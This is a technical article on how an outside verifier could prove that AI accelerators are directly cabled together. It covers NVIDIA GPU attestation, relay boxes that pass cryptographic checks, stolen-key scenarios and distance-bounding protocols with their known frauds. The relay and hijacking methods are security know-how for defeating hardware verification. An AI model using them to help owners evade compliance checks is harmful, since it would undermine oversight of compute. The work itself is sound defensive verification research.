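Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, has a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe. It assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one confidential virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the host. All twelve devices attest, but NVLink traffic stays unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the mode's verification tool, these GPUs encrypt data in their copy engines, the units that move data between memories, and sending NVLink traffic through them would add delay. The mode instead "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data". When NVIDIA released the mode, it listed the removal of NVLink encryption among the changes and gave performance as the reason.

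In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asked whether a physical attacker could read this traffic. According to the reply, an attacker could, but would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The more basic problem for an adjacency proof is that nothing in a Hopper server's NVLink traffic proves which chip sent it, even if every chip has attested successfully.

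Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at or near the full speed of the link. Software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver 580, issued the same month, list only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell. A customer later reported in the forum thread that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

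NVIDIA has also measured how much confidential computing slows its HGX B300 server. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning it on reduced throughput for the language model Qwen3.5-397B by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent with driver 595, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. This is the slowdown from the whole confidential mode, and NVIDIA attributes it to launching work on the GPU and moving data from the host, not to NVLink. The test covered inference only, and training puts much more traffic on the links.

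The comparison also left out the symmetric-memory option in SGLang, the software that served the model. That option can speed up communication among GPUs. Users have reported a much larger slowdown than NVIDIA measured, as well as the loss of NVLink multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because they could reveal what the chip is computing. A development mode turns them back on. If the disabled counters include the port traffic counters a verifier would want, NVIDIA would have to provide those readings another way, perhaps in the signed report.

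NVIDIA advertises a single security domain for Vera Rubin NVL72, covering its 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the interconnects between them. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM attestation among the features of the NVLink 6 switch chip, so the parts can at least identify themselves. But combining the reports of more than a hundred devices is harder than attesting each one. The abstract of a conference talk by two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), lists "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the remaining challenges.

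One difficulty is that the signing key may not be in the chip it authenticates. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the key for each component in the previous generation's rack switches is either in the component itself or in a separate security chip. A valid signature from a separate chip shows only that the security chip is genuine, so the verifier relies on the board design to ensure that the switch beside it is the right one.

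### What a GPU reports about its links

An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver. The verifier compares the hashes in the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version. These hashes can't identify a GPU's link partner, because the reference values are the same for every GPU running that version.

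The further data can include information about links. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 claims that NVIDIA's current software can produce about a GPU after checking the report. Most concern certificates, firmware and the nonce, but an optional one lists the GPU's interfaces to NVLink switches. For switches, NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has optional fields for the switch's interface identifier and its interfaces to GPUs. In a complete Hopper server, the claims should list four switches for each GPU and eight GPUs for each switch, so a verifier could check all 32 connections from both ends.

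NVIDIA's tool for Protected PCIe performs some kind of topology check. According to the tool's *Architecture* page, it attests the GPUs, then the switches, and finally checks that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration". The page doesn't specify which fields this final check compares. Users can supply the device reports from a file instead of having the tool collect them live.

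In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches, then prints "SUCCESS" for each stage. This suits a cloud customer, who runs the tool inside a protected virtual machine. An outside verifier can't rely on the printed result, because the chips' owner could modify the tool to print anything. The verifier would have to choose the nonces, obtain the signed reports, and repeat the comparison on its own computer.

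The listed GPU claims don't include a port number, a link speed, the key in use on a link or the identity of another GPU. Even if the interface lists are accurate, the verifier learns only that two GPUs report connections to the same switch. The verifier has to infer from the switch's design that the GPUs can communicate at full speed. It also needs to know how a GPU obtains a switch's identifier. If the GPU simply accepts an identifier sent over an unencrypted link, another device could send the same one.

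### Why a relay passes every check

Suppose NVIDIA or another manufacturer fixed all of this, so that both chips authenticate, agree on a key, and encrypt every packet in their link hardware. If the keys have not leaked and the firmware works correctly, a successful run would prove that two genuine chips share a key and have exchanged traffic that nobody without the key could read or alter.

Two accelerators can authenticate each other without sharing a direct link. Suppose accelerator A is in one building and accelerator B in another, and the owner connects each to a relay box, with an optical fibre between the boxes. When A requests B's certificate, the boxes pass the request to B and the reply back to A. The boxes don't have the session key, and they don't need it because they forward each encrypted packet once, unchanged and in order. Every signature, authentication tag and message count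 is therefore the same as it would have been over a short cable.

Better cryptography cannot detect a relay that forwards messages unchanged, because a signature or tag check depends only on the content of the messages. Only measurements of the path itself can reveal the relay.

Confidential computing doesn't need to solve this problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur list one of its goals as preventing an interposer, a device inserted into a connection such as PCIe, from leaking data. An interposer that can't read the data it forwards doesn't compromise confidentiality, so the GPU doesn't have to detect it to meet that goal. Legitimate equipment such as a retimer also forwards packets without knowing the key, and the two chips authenticate as usual.

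The relay also doesn't have to imitate a cable perfectly. On PCIe, IDE encrypts the packets that carry data, but not the signals that neighbouring ports use to set up the connection, acknowledge packets and control the flow of data. Each relay box can therefore set up an ordinary connection with the chip beside it and answer those signals itself, sending only the encrypted packets over the long distance to the other box.

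### Adding link details to the signed report

A manufacturer could make relaying harder by having each chip sign more information about the link. For example, chip A could sign a report containing:

- the verifier's nonce
- the identities of A and B
- a hash of the messages that set up their session key
- the number of the port that uses this key
- the port's speed, its width in lanes, and how often it has gone through link training, the process in which two ports adjust to each other before sending data

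B would sign the corresponding report, and the verifier would check that the two agree. The nonce stops the owner from submitting an old report. The partner's identity and the session hash stop the owner from presenting the reports from A and B as a pair when A is really connected to C and B to D.

Without the port number, A and B could run the whole exchange through their hosts and an ordinary network, never using a scale-up port, and an owner could claim several direct cables on one port. The link hardware has to supply the number, because an owner who controls the driver could make it report any port. Where to place this check is part of designing the full procedure.

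The link-training record shows that some device responded on that port at full speed. If an inspector confirms that a cable runs directly between two chips, the owner can't later insert a relay without interrupting the connection, and the ports would then have to train again. An unchanged count of link-training runs is therefore evidence that the cable is still as the inspector left it. A higher count proves little, though, because ports also retrain after errors and restarts.

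These checks still don't prove that the link is direct. If the relay boxes have compatible ports, A trains with the first box and B with the second, both at full speed. A then authenticates B through the boxes and accurately reports that port 3 is up and carries a session with B. The relay succeeds because A identifies its partner from the encrypted messages but cannot identify the device that trained with its port.

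Adding a secret number to the training signals wouldn't help, because the boxes could forward that too. The extra details do make the relay more expensive, because software and an ordinary network are no longer enough. The cheater now needs hardware that can train with a proprietary port, handle its full data rate and stay in place whenever the verifier might ask for a report. This would probably deter a dishonest cloud provider, but a government with its own chip engineers could build such hardware.

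### If a key is stolen

All of the above depends on each chip's private key remaining secret. Physical attacks have already extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and the owner of an accelerator has years of undisturbed access to it. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode defends against. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that opening a chip's package to probe it is likely to destroy the silicon. That risk is a strong deterrent to an attacker with one GPU, but an owner with ten thousand could destroy several while trying to extract a key and still have plenty left.

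The damage depends on which key leaks. Because an NVIDIA GPU's attestation key depends partly on its firmware, a thief who has only that key can't derive the one for the next firmware version.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | read and forge the traffic of one session | the chips agree on a new key |
| Attestation key | sign false reports as that chip, for one firmware version | the verifier stops accepting that version |
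| Device identity key | certify new attestation keys for that chip | the manufacturer revokes the chip's certificate |
| Manufacturer's signing key | issue certificates for chips that don't exist | the manufacturer revokes or replaces the signing certificate |

Revocation works only if someone discovers the theft, and an owner who stole the key from its own chip has no reason to report it. The verifier's best chance of discovering it is to see the key used in two places, for instance if a copy attests to one set of neighbours and the original chip attests to another. The owner can avoid that contradiction by keeping the original switched off or by running it without ever having it attest.

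An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can make each of the later tests return a correct measurement of the wrong device. A timing test may measure the distance to a small circuit that holds a copy of the key. A bandwidth test shows that data can reach that circuit quickly, so the circuit needs a fast port and enough memory to handle the data. This makes the fake more expensive, but it still doesn't need to be able to train a model. If the verifier records a cable's electrical characteristics with the fake already attached, the same fake will match that record at every later visit.

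The search for hidden links is the most vulnerable to an owner who has the chips' keys, because it relies on chips to report all their connections. With the keys of both chips on a hidden link, the owner can sign lists of neighbours that omit it. Measuring the declared links wouldn't expose the omission, because the owner could have described those links accurately.

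## Bounding distance by round-trip time

A relay needs time to forward messages, even if it leaves them unchanged. Distance-bounding protocols measure how long the answer to an unpredictable challenge takes and turn that time into an upper limit on distance. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) described the first such protocol based on timing single bits. Most later work concerns radio devices such as contactless cards, so only part of it applies to accelerators.

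### From time to distance

Suppose a path of length *d* connects accelerators A and B. The round-trip time, RTT, consists of the time on the path, which is 2*d* divided by the signal's speed, and the processing delay in the electronics. Let *v* be the fastest signal speed an adversary could use, and *t_p* the least possible processing delay. Then

RTT ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *t_p*

and therefore

*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t_p*)/2.

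For example, if A measures a round trip of 174 ns and the electronics need at least 154 ns, the signal spent at most 20 ns traveling to B and back. Since the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum (0.3 m/ns), B is at most 3 m away.

Signals in a cable travel at about 0.2 m/ns, so an error of one nanosecond in the round trip changes the calculated distance by about 10 cm. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same error changes it by 15 cm. The verifier should use the higher speed because it can't assume that a cheating owner sends the signal through an ordinary cable. Microwaves in air, for example, travel about 50 per cent faster than signals in a cable.

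The choice of *t_p* needs the same caution. If the verifier overestimates this minimum delay, it subtracts too much, and a distant chip appears close. Underestimating it only loosens the bound, so setting *t_p* to zero is always safe, though the bound may then be too loose to be useful.

A practical test also has to let honest chips pass. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, give the usual rule for wireless devices, which accepts an answer if it arrives within 2*d*_max/*c* + *t*_max. Here *d*_max is the permitted distance, *c* the speed of light and *t*_max the time allowed for processing. The allowance has to cover the slowest honest answer, but a relay may be forwarding to a chip that happens to answer quickly. Suppose the honest cable has length *L* and signal speed *u*, and honest processing delays vary by *J* from fastest to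 slowest. The greatest distance from which an answer could still pass is

*D* = (*v*/*u*)*L* + *vJ*/2.

For a 2 m cable, this is 3 m plus 15 cm for every nanosecond of variation. A long processing delay does little harm if it is constant and the chip is honest, but an unpredictable one can mask the delay the relay adds. *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) makes the same point about radio devices.

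### The Brands–Chaum protocol

A timing test is worthless if a box next to A can produce the answers itself. Brands and Chaum prevent this by making each answer depend on secrets that only B has. With *n* rounds, the basic protocol runs as follows:

1. A chooses *n* random challenge bits, and B chooses *n* random reply bits. Both keep them secret.
2. A sends its first challenge bit and starts a timer. B immediately sends back its first reply bit, and A records the time. They repeat this for each of the other bits.
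3. B signs the full list of challenges it received and replies it sent. A checks the signature and compares the list with its own.

Suppose B is far away and the owner has put a relay box beside A. If the box waits for B's reply, the reply arrives late. If it guesses the reply bit, it is right half the time. It can also send B a guessed challenge bit early, so that it has the true reply in time, but B later signs the guessed challenge, which matches A's real one only half the time. The relay's chance of passing all *n* rounds is therefore (1/2)^*n*, which for 64 rounds is one in 1.8 × 10^19.

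In this basic version, B could cheat by sending its reply before the challenge arrives. In a variant, B chooses secret bits in advance and sends A a hash that commits B to them. Each reply is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the challenge bit and the secret bit, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. B can't work out the reply without the challenge. At the end, B reveals the secret bits along with the signature.

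### The Hancke–Kuhn protocol

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, removed the final signature so that cheap contactless cards could take part. Their version requires A and B to share a secret key, which two accelerators would have after a key exchange:

1. A sends B a nonce. B can send one of its own in return.
2. Each feeds the key and the nonces into the same pseudorandom function, which produces 2*n* bits that look random to anyone without the key. Each splits the result into two lists of *n* bits.
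3. A sends a random challenge bit. B replies with the next bit from the first list if the challenge is 0, or from the second list if it is 1, and discards the other. A times the reply, and they repeat this *n* times.
4. A checks the replies against its own copy of the lists.

If the lists begin 1001 and 0111 and the first four challenges are 0, 1, 0 and 0, B replies 1, 1, 0 and 1. B's nonce prevents an attacker from learning every bit by running the protocol twice with the same lists and opposite challenges.

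The relay box can again query B early with guessed challenges. Half the time, the guess is correct and the box gets the right reply. Otherwise, B has discarded the bit that the box needs, so the box has to guess the reply, which works half the time. Its chance of passing a round is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4, and its chance of passing all *n* rounds is (3/4)^*n*.

Over 64 rounds, the owner's chance of guessing correctly is about one in 99 million, far higher than with Brands and Chaum's protocol. An owner who could try once a second without penalty would have better than a one-in-four chance of success within a year. Matching the security of 64 Brands–Chaum rounds takes 155 Hancke–Kuhn rounds. In return, the Hancke–Kuhn protocol needs no signature, and Hancke and Kuhn note in a poster that it tolerates bit errors in the timed phase. But allowing some wrong replies makes guessing easier, so the verifier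 needs more rounds to compensate.

Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol proves the distance bound only to the device that does the timing. It proves nothing to a third party who doesn't trust that device. In an adjacency proof, one of the owner's accelerators does the timing, so it has to sign its measurement, and the outside verifier has to trust its clock and firmware.

### Adapting the protocols to a fast link

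The original protocols used one-bit rounds because the channels were slow. Hancke and Kuhn calculated that a standard contactless card's data channel, with a bandwidth of about 300 kHz, can resolve distance only to about a kilometre. They proposed using separate short radio pulses for the timed bits.

On a 200 Gb/s link, a 64-bit nonce lasts 0.32 ns, equivalent to about 3 cm of cable. Splitting it into single bits would improve the distance estimate by a few centimetres at most, so A can send the whole challenge at once. A version of the Brands–Chaum variant for accelerators could run like this:

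1. B chooses a random 64-bit secret and sends A a hash of it.
2. A sends an unpredictable 64-bit challenge and starts counting.
3. B sends back the XOR of the challenge and the secret.
4. A stops counting when the reply arrives.
5. B reveals the secret and signs it together with the challenge it received. A checks everything and signs the measured time.

Without the final signature, a relay box could send B a made-up challenge early, work out the secret from the reply, and answer A's real challenge instantly, all undetected. The signature reveals the attack because it covers the challenge B received, which won't match A's unless the box guessed all 64 bits.

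Signing happens after the timed exchange because it takes too long and its duration varies. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020), which concerns how to tell whether an attestation comes from the intended device, gives the same reasons for not timing signed reports. Distance bounding tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds, and signing time varies by more than that even on newer security hardware. The timed exchange can use XOR instead, which needs only a few logic gates.

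A and B can repeat the exchange thousands of times with fresh secrets and use the shortest valid time. Traffic and queuing can only lengthen an honest round trip, so one quick, correct answer establishes the bound. Even with a million attempts, a relay that guesses would have only about a one in 18 trillion chance of ever being right. Repetition doesn't remove uncertainty about the minimum processing delay, which may differ between two chips of the same model or change when a link retrains.

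The electronics at each end are the bigger difficulty. Fast links make bit errors, so the sender adds check bits to each block of data, and the receiver normally collects the whole block before correcting it. A standard block on fast Ethernet has 5,440 bits and takes about 27 ns to arrive at 200 Gb/s, 85 times as long as the nonce takes. Blocks can arrive much faster on a wide link. Sixth-generation PCIe groups data into 256-byte units, and a 16-lane link carries each one in 2 ns.

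If the nonce could fall anywhere in an Ethernet block, the wait would vary by up to 27 ns in each direction, which would add about 8 m to *D*. Putting the nonce in a fixed position avoids this. The timed bits could also skip error correction. With one wrong bit in 10,000, about 1.3 per cent of exchanges would fail, and the chips could repeat them. But this would require new circuitry in the port.

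Buffers add delay too. The receiver recovers the sender's clock from the incoming signal, then uses a small buffer to align the data with its own clock. The buffer's delay can change by a clock cycle or more each time the link starts, and one cycle at 1 GHz corresponds to 10 cm of cable.

### A latency budget

The budget below is for an exchange over a 2 m copper cable, timed in the port. The cable and block times are calculated from the speeds already given. The other entries are round numbers assumed for illustration, not measurements of NVLink or any other product.

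| Part of the round trip | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, 2 m each way | 20 ns | 0.2 m/ns |
| Collecting an error-correction block at each end | 54 ns | 5,440 bits at 200 Gb/s |
| Decoding, buffering and clock recovery | 90 ns | assumed |
| Preparing the reply | 10 ns | assumed |
| Total | 174 ns | |

The cable accounts for only about 11 per cent of the round-trip time. A verifier who knew nothing about the electronics and set the processing delay *t_p* to zero would still get a bound of 26 m, which might show that the chips are in the same room. To tighten the bound to a few metres, the verifier has to know *t_p* to within a few nanoseconds.

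Dedicated hardware can respond much faster. Ranganathan and colleagues list radio prototypes with processing delays of about 100, 40, 3 and 1 ns. The fastest reflects the challenge on another frequency without interpreting it, so it can't run most distance-bounding protocols, including the two above. They show how much time a special circuit might save, but none had to share a port with an accelerator's ordinary traffic.

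A relay is detectable if it adds more delay than the variation the verifier has to allow for. The next table compares three levels of variation: 5 ns for timing in the port, 50 ns for timing in the link controller behind it, and 500 ns for timing in software. These levels are also assumptions, as are the delays for the host and network-card routes. Each relay box adds 5 ns in each direction.

| Path used instead of the direct cable | Added round-trip time | 5 ns variation | 50 ns variation | 500 ns variation |
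|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay box and 1 m more cable | 20 ns | exposed | hidden | hidden |
| Two relay boxes and 18 m more fibre | 200 ns | exposed | exposed | hidden |
| Through host memory over PCIe | 1,000 ns | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Through network cards in the same rack | 2,000 ns | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Two relay boxes and 498 m more fibre | 5,000 ns | exposed | exposed | exposed |

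On these assumptions, software timing would detect that one chip had been moved to another building, but not to the next row of racks. Detecting a small relay inside the rack would require timing in the port, and even that could miss a fast enough relay on a cable of the original length. Missing such a relay is a serious problem only if the verifier needs to confirm that nothing sits on the cable, not just that the chips are still together.

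Software may do better than the table suggests if it averages many readings. The 15.5 ns difference that Alpay and Alpay detected inside a B200 is about the time a signal takes to make a round trip over 1.5 m of cable. But a test between two GPUs would also have to deal with link buffers, retransmissions and other traffic, and would need a reliable reference for a direct link.

A known switch between A and B weakens the bound. If the switch normally adds 200 ns to the round trip, an owner who bypassed it could use that time for 20 m of extra cable. The verifier can avoid this by having A measure its distance to the switch and the switch measure its distance to B.

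A short distance also doesn't show which cable carried the message. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* points out that an acceptable distance doesn't always identify a device, since several may be in range. In a 72-GPU rack, most or all pairs might pass a test with a limit of a few metres. The signature in the protocol identifies B, but the signed report must also name the port that A and B used.

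### Which clock and which circuit

A needs only one clock, because it measures the interval between two events in its own port. The clock doesn't have to be synchronized with B's or set to the time of day. An ordinary crystal oscillator with an error of 100 parts per million would change the measurement of a 174 ns interval by less than 0.02 ns, or about 2 mm of cable. The counter's step size matters more, since a step of one nanosecond corresponds to 10 cm of cable.

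However, the owner may control the clock, because a chip usually derives its internal clocks from a reference signal that the circuit board supplies. To hide a relay that adds 20 ns, the owner would have to slow A's clock by about 10 per cent, so that 194 ns registered as 174 ns. A simple oscillator inside the chip could detect a change that large. Hancke and Kuhn proposed a filter for cards that take their clock from the reader, to stop anyone from running the card at twice its normal speed. An accelerator would need a stricter check, because a change of only 10 per cent could hide the relay.

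The timestamp should come from a circuit as close to the pins as possible. Hancke and Kuhn explain that synchronisation, error detection and retransmission make a message's arrival time imprecise before the message reaches application software. They were writing about radio, but accelerator links have most of the same stages. A timestamp taken after these stages includes their delays, which the verifier then has to estimate and subtract.

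PCIe already has a feature that measures delay in hardware. Precision Time Measurement (PTM) lets connected devices align their clocks. The first device records time *t*1 when it sends a request, the second records *t*2 when the request arrives and *t*3 when it replies, and the first records *t*4 when the reply arrives. If the delay is the same in both directions, the one-way delay is

((*t*4 − *t*1) − (*t*3 − *t*2))/2.

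This has the same form as the distance inequality, but it subtracts the time the second device held the message instead of an assumed minimum. The wait can therefore vary from 100 ns in one reply to 300 ns in the next without affecting the bound, provided the second device reports it honestly and its clock runs at the right rate. Each interval uses a single device's clock, so the two clocks don't have to show the same time.

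PTM isn't a security protocol, though. Its requests contain no unpredictable challenge, and it works one connection at a time, so a relay box could answer A's request itself and appear to be a nearby device. A secure version would put the challenge and reply into the timed messages and have each chip sign its timestamps. PTM still shows that ordinary computer ports can take the four timestamps in hardware.

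### Experiments with smartcards and security chips

In 2007, a research team adapted the Hancke–Kuhn protocol to the wired contacts of a bank card. The team had first built a relay that made a genuine card appear to be in a distant terminal. Existing equipment tolerated an extra delay of three seconds, long enough for light to travel to a card 450,000 km away and back.

The team's prototype ran 64 one-bit rounds. A 200 MHz clock on the terminal side gave it a resolution of 1.5 m. On a 30 cm wire, the signal took 2.16 ns to travel one way. The reply wasn't ready 15 ns after the terminal circuit sent the clock edge that triggered it, but it was correct at 20 ns. The prototype also worked over 1 m and 2 m. The team estimated that an ideal attacker using every available trick would have to be within about 6 m.

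This experiment is the closest precedent for timing a cable between two chips, and it used less than 0.5 per cent of a reprogrammable chip. But both ends of the link were on that chip, connected by a loop of wire. The card side ran at about 1.56 MHz and had no error correction or high-speed receiver. The experiment shows that a separate timing circuit can be small and precise, but not that an accelerator port could match that precision through its normal data path.

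*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the timed loop includes the signature, made by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip usually soldered to a computer's motherboard. The paper considers a fake public kiosk that forwards a user's attestation requests to the genuine kiosk elsewhere. To detect this, the user's smartcard asks the TPM for a long series of signed reports called quotes. The TPM's own counter timestamps the start and end of the series, and the card compares the total time with earlier measurements of an honest machine.

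A run of 200 quotes took about 149 seconds, or about 0.75 seconds per quote. From the variation in their measurements, Fink and colleagues calculated that a relay would go undetected if it added less than 0.82 ms to the whole run. Sending the necessary data within that time would require a connection of at least 14.8 Gb/s, which they considered too fast for wireless links of the period. A single Ethernet link can now carry 400 Gb/s, 27 times that rate. The 0.82 ms limit allows about 4 microseconds per quote, enough for a signal to travel some 400 m of cable there and back if sending the data took no time.

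The 14.8 Gb/s figure is also less reliable than it appears. Fink and colleagues timed the TPM and the smartcard separately, never tested the complete path, and calculated the variation from only the largest cluster of results. In the TPM timings they list, 46 of 398 honest runs finished roughly 4 or 8 ms after the main cluster, so a 0.82 ms limit would have rejected about one honest run in nine. They acknowledge that false alarms are likely.

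*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same attack on Intel's SGX, which runs protected programs called enclaves on an untrusted computer. Malicious software on the target computer can redirect an attestation to a machine the attacker controls, which then receives the secrets meant for the target. The paper proposes attaching a small trusted device, such as a USB device, to the target computer to check that the enclave is nearby. An inspector could do something similar with accelerators by plugging a trusted timing device into a scale-up port. The verifier would not have to trust the owner's chip to measure the time, but the test would cover only the path from the device to the accelerator, not the path between two accelerators.

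Soldering a TPM to a motherboard provides some evidence that the two belong together. *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) loses that evidence by putting the TPM on a phone's removable SIM card, because an attacker could move the card to another device or relay its messages. The paper suggests either a trusted program on the phone's processor that stands between the card and other software, or distance bounding between the card and the phone. Two accelerators joined by a removable cable present a similar problem. In both cases a trusted component that is fixed in place can help, but an outside verifier has to know that it hasn't moved.

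### The same inequality over the internet

Proposals to locate AI chips by timing their replies to trusted servers use the distance inequality over much longer distances. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a signal speed of about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a one-way delay of 5 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further.

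In fibre, an error of one millisecond in the round-trip time changes the calculated distance by 100 km, and an error of one nanosecond changes it by 10 cm. The 154 ns of electronics delay in the latency budget would change it by only about 15 m. The main uncertainty comes from the network. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

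Choosing *v* is difficult here too. An owner with a private fibre line can beat the delays normal on the public internet, so estimates based on typical traffic aren't safe. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safe, but ordinary connections are so much slower that a chip in a permitted place may be unable to prove it is there. IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A direct cable is much more predictable, and using the vacuum speed for it only raises the bound from 2 m to 3 m.

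IAPS describes location estimates accurate to between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method. Such estimates may show that a chip is in the wrong country, but they can't distinguish two chips in one rack from two in neighbouring cities. The internet method has the advantage that the verifier can run the timing servers itself, whereas the clock for timing between two accelerators is inside a chip that the owner controls.

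## Relay, distance fraud and collusion against timing proofs

*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, classifies attacks on timing proofs by whether the device that answers is honest, whether it cheats alone, and whether any of its helpers is honest. The four resulting types are relay attacks, distance fraud, distance hijacking and, roughly, what the older literature calls terrorist fraud. The published results come from contactless cards, radio devices and mathematical proofs, so applying them to accelerators relies on reasoning rather than tests. As before, A is the chip that measures the time and B is the chip that answers.

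### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, A and B are both honest, and someone else forwards their messages so that they appear close. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) traces the idea to a 1976 puzzle in which a girl plays two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, so she is certain to win one game or draw both. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had claimed that an identification scheme would stay secure after a million uses in a Mafia-owned shop. The reply that the shop could forward the messages to another shop gave the attack its older name, mafia fraud.

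A relay too slow to pass the timing test can still guess the replies, and with *n* one-bit rounds even random guesses succeed with probability (1/2)^*n*. Several designs for cheap cards try to approach this limit without a final signature by making each reply depend on all the earlier challenges. The best of them needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Accelerators can easily compute a signature, so they don't need these designs.

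### Distance fraud

In distance fraud, B is dishonest and works alone. It replies before the challenge arrives, and each nanosecond it gains makes it appear 15 cm closer.

Making the reply depend on the challenge defends against early replies. In the Brands–Chaum variant, B has already committed to its secret bits, so an early reply is right only half the time in each round. The Hancke–Kuhn protocol is weaker because B knows both lists of reply bits in advance. The lists agree in about half of the positions, where B can safely answer early. B has to guess in the other positions, so its chance of success per round is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as for a relay.

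B must also have no influence over the challenges. Some protocols include challenges that both sides know beforehand, which lets an honest B notice a relay that sends the wrong ones. But the more control B has over the challenges, the less the protocol resists distance fraud, as Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine (2014) point out in *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds*. In their design, only the measuring device chooses the challenges.

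For an adjacency proof, this means A should generate the timed challenge itself. If the outside verifier chose the challenge and sent it unencrypted, the owner could read it as it crossed their network and give it to B early. The signed report can still include the verifier's nonce to show that the test is recent. The drawback is that A needs a random-number generator that the owner can't predict or replace.

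Sending the whole challenge at once allows another attack. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) showed that a dishonest device can guess the last bit of a long challenge and start its reply early, succeeding half the time. Each additional guessed bit gains up to two bit periods and halves the chance of success. At 1 Mb/s, a typical speed for a simple radio, one guessed bit could hide 300 m of distance. At 200 Gb/s, a bit lasts 5 picoseconds, so one guessed bit could hide only about 1.5 mm. An owner who guessed 20 bits would hide 3 cm and succeed once in a million attempts, so the attack is serious for slow radios but negligible for accelerator links.

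### Distance hijacking

In distance hijacking, a distant, dishonest B presents the answers of C, an honest chip near A, as its own. C follows the protocol and doesn't cooperate in the fraud.

The accelerator protocol in the previous section is open to this attack. C sends A the hash of its secret, receives the challenge and replies promptly. The owner then blocks C's final message and has B sign the same values with B's own key. B's signature is valid and covers the exchange that A timed, so A reports that B is close. An attacker on a radio channel would have to jam C's signature, but the owner of a data centre controls the hosts and cables and can discard it. A rack of 72 GPUs also gives the owner many honest neighbours to exploit.

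Cremers and colleagues found hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined, including all three Brands–Chaum protocols. Hancke–Kuhn resisted hijacking because its reply bits come from a key that A and B share and C doesn't have.

Encrypting the untimed messages doesn't solve the problem, because B can open one secure session with A, posing as the answering chip, and another with C, posing as the measuring chip. B passes C's hash on to A, C answers A's timed challenge directly, and B signs the result. XORing B's identity with the reply isn't enough either. If two identities differ in only *k* bits, an attacker has to guess only those bits and succeeds with probability (1/2)^*k*. The identities of chips with consecutive serial numbers might differ in only one or two bits.

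A sound repair is to have B hash its identity together with its secret in the first step. C's hash then includes C's identity, and B can't make a matching hash with its own identity because C doesn't reveal the secret until the timed exchange is over. The repair adds no messages or cryptographic operations, so an accelerator protocol should include it.

Even Hancke–Kuhn can fail if chips run two timing protocols with compatible timed phases, because an owner may be able to use the replies from one in the other. A manufacturer that introduced a new protocol would have to retire the old one or keep the two clearly separate, which is awkward in a data centre with several generations of chips.

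### Terrorist fraud

In terrorist fraud, a dishonest B helps an accomplice near A pass the test, but doesn't share its long-term key or anything else that would let the accomplice pass later tests alone.

Suppose a compromised B is in another building and the accomplice is a small box beside A. B chooses its 64-bit secret, sends A the hash and gives the secret to the box. When A's challenge arrives, the box XORs it with the secret and replies at once. It also forwards the challenge to B, which signs it together with the secret. All of A's checks succeed. Including B's identity in the hash makes no difference, because B did choose the secret. With Hancke–Kuhn, B would instead give the box both lists of reply bits.

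The usual defence is to design the replies so that B cannot help the accomplice without revealing its key. The first list of replies is a fresh random string *a*, and the second is *a* XOR *x*, where *x* is B's long-term key. An accomplice who can answer either challenge has both lists and can XOR them to recover *x*.

Such a scheme can leak the key to outsiders too. Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2009), in *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, broke one that used this defence. If B's nonce repeats, it produces the same *a*, and an eavesdropper who sees both possible replies at one position learns a bit of the key. The attack depends on short nonces, which cheap tags tend to use. A 32-bit nonce has an even chance of repeating within about 77,000 sessions, while a 128-bit nonce would need more than 10^19. An accelerator can easily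 use the longer nonce, but a mistake here would be serious because the eavesdropper is the owner, who could extract an honest chip's key just by recording the traffic on its cable.

The defence also assumes that B's controller doesn't want the accomplice to have the key. A cardholder may worry that an accomplice will impersonate them later, but in a data centre the same owner controls both B and the box, and loses little by copying a key from one to the other. Clulow and colleagues leave this fraud out of their analysis for a similar reason: a malicious device can always give its keys to a colluder.

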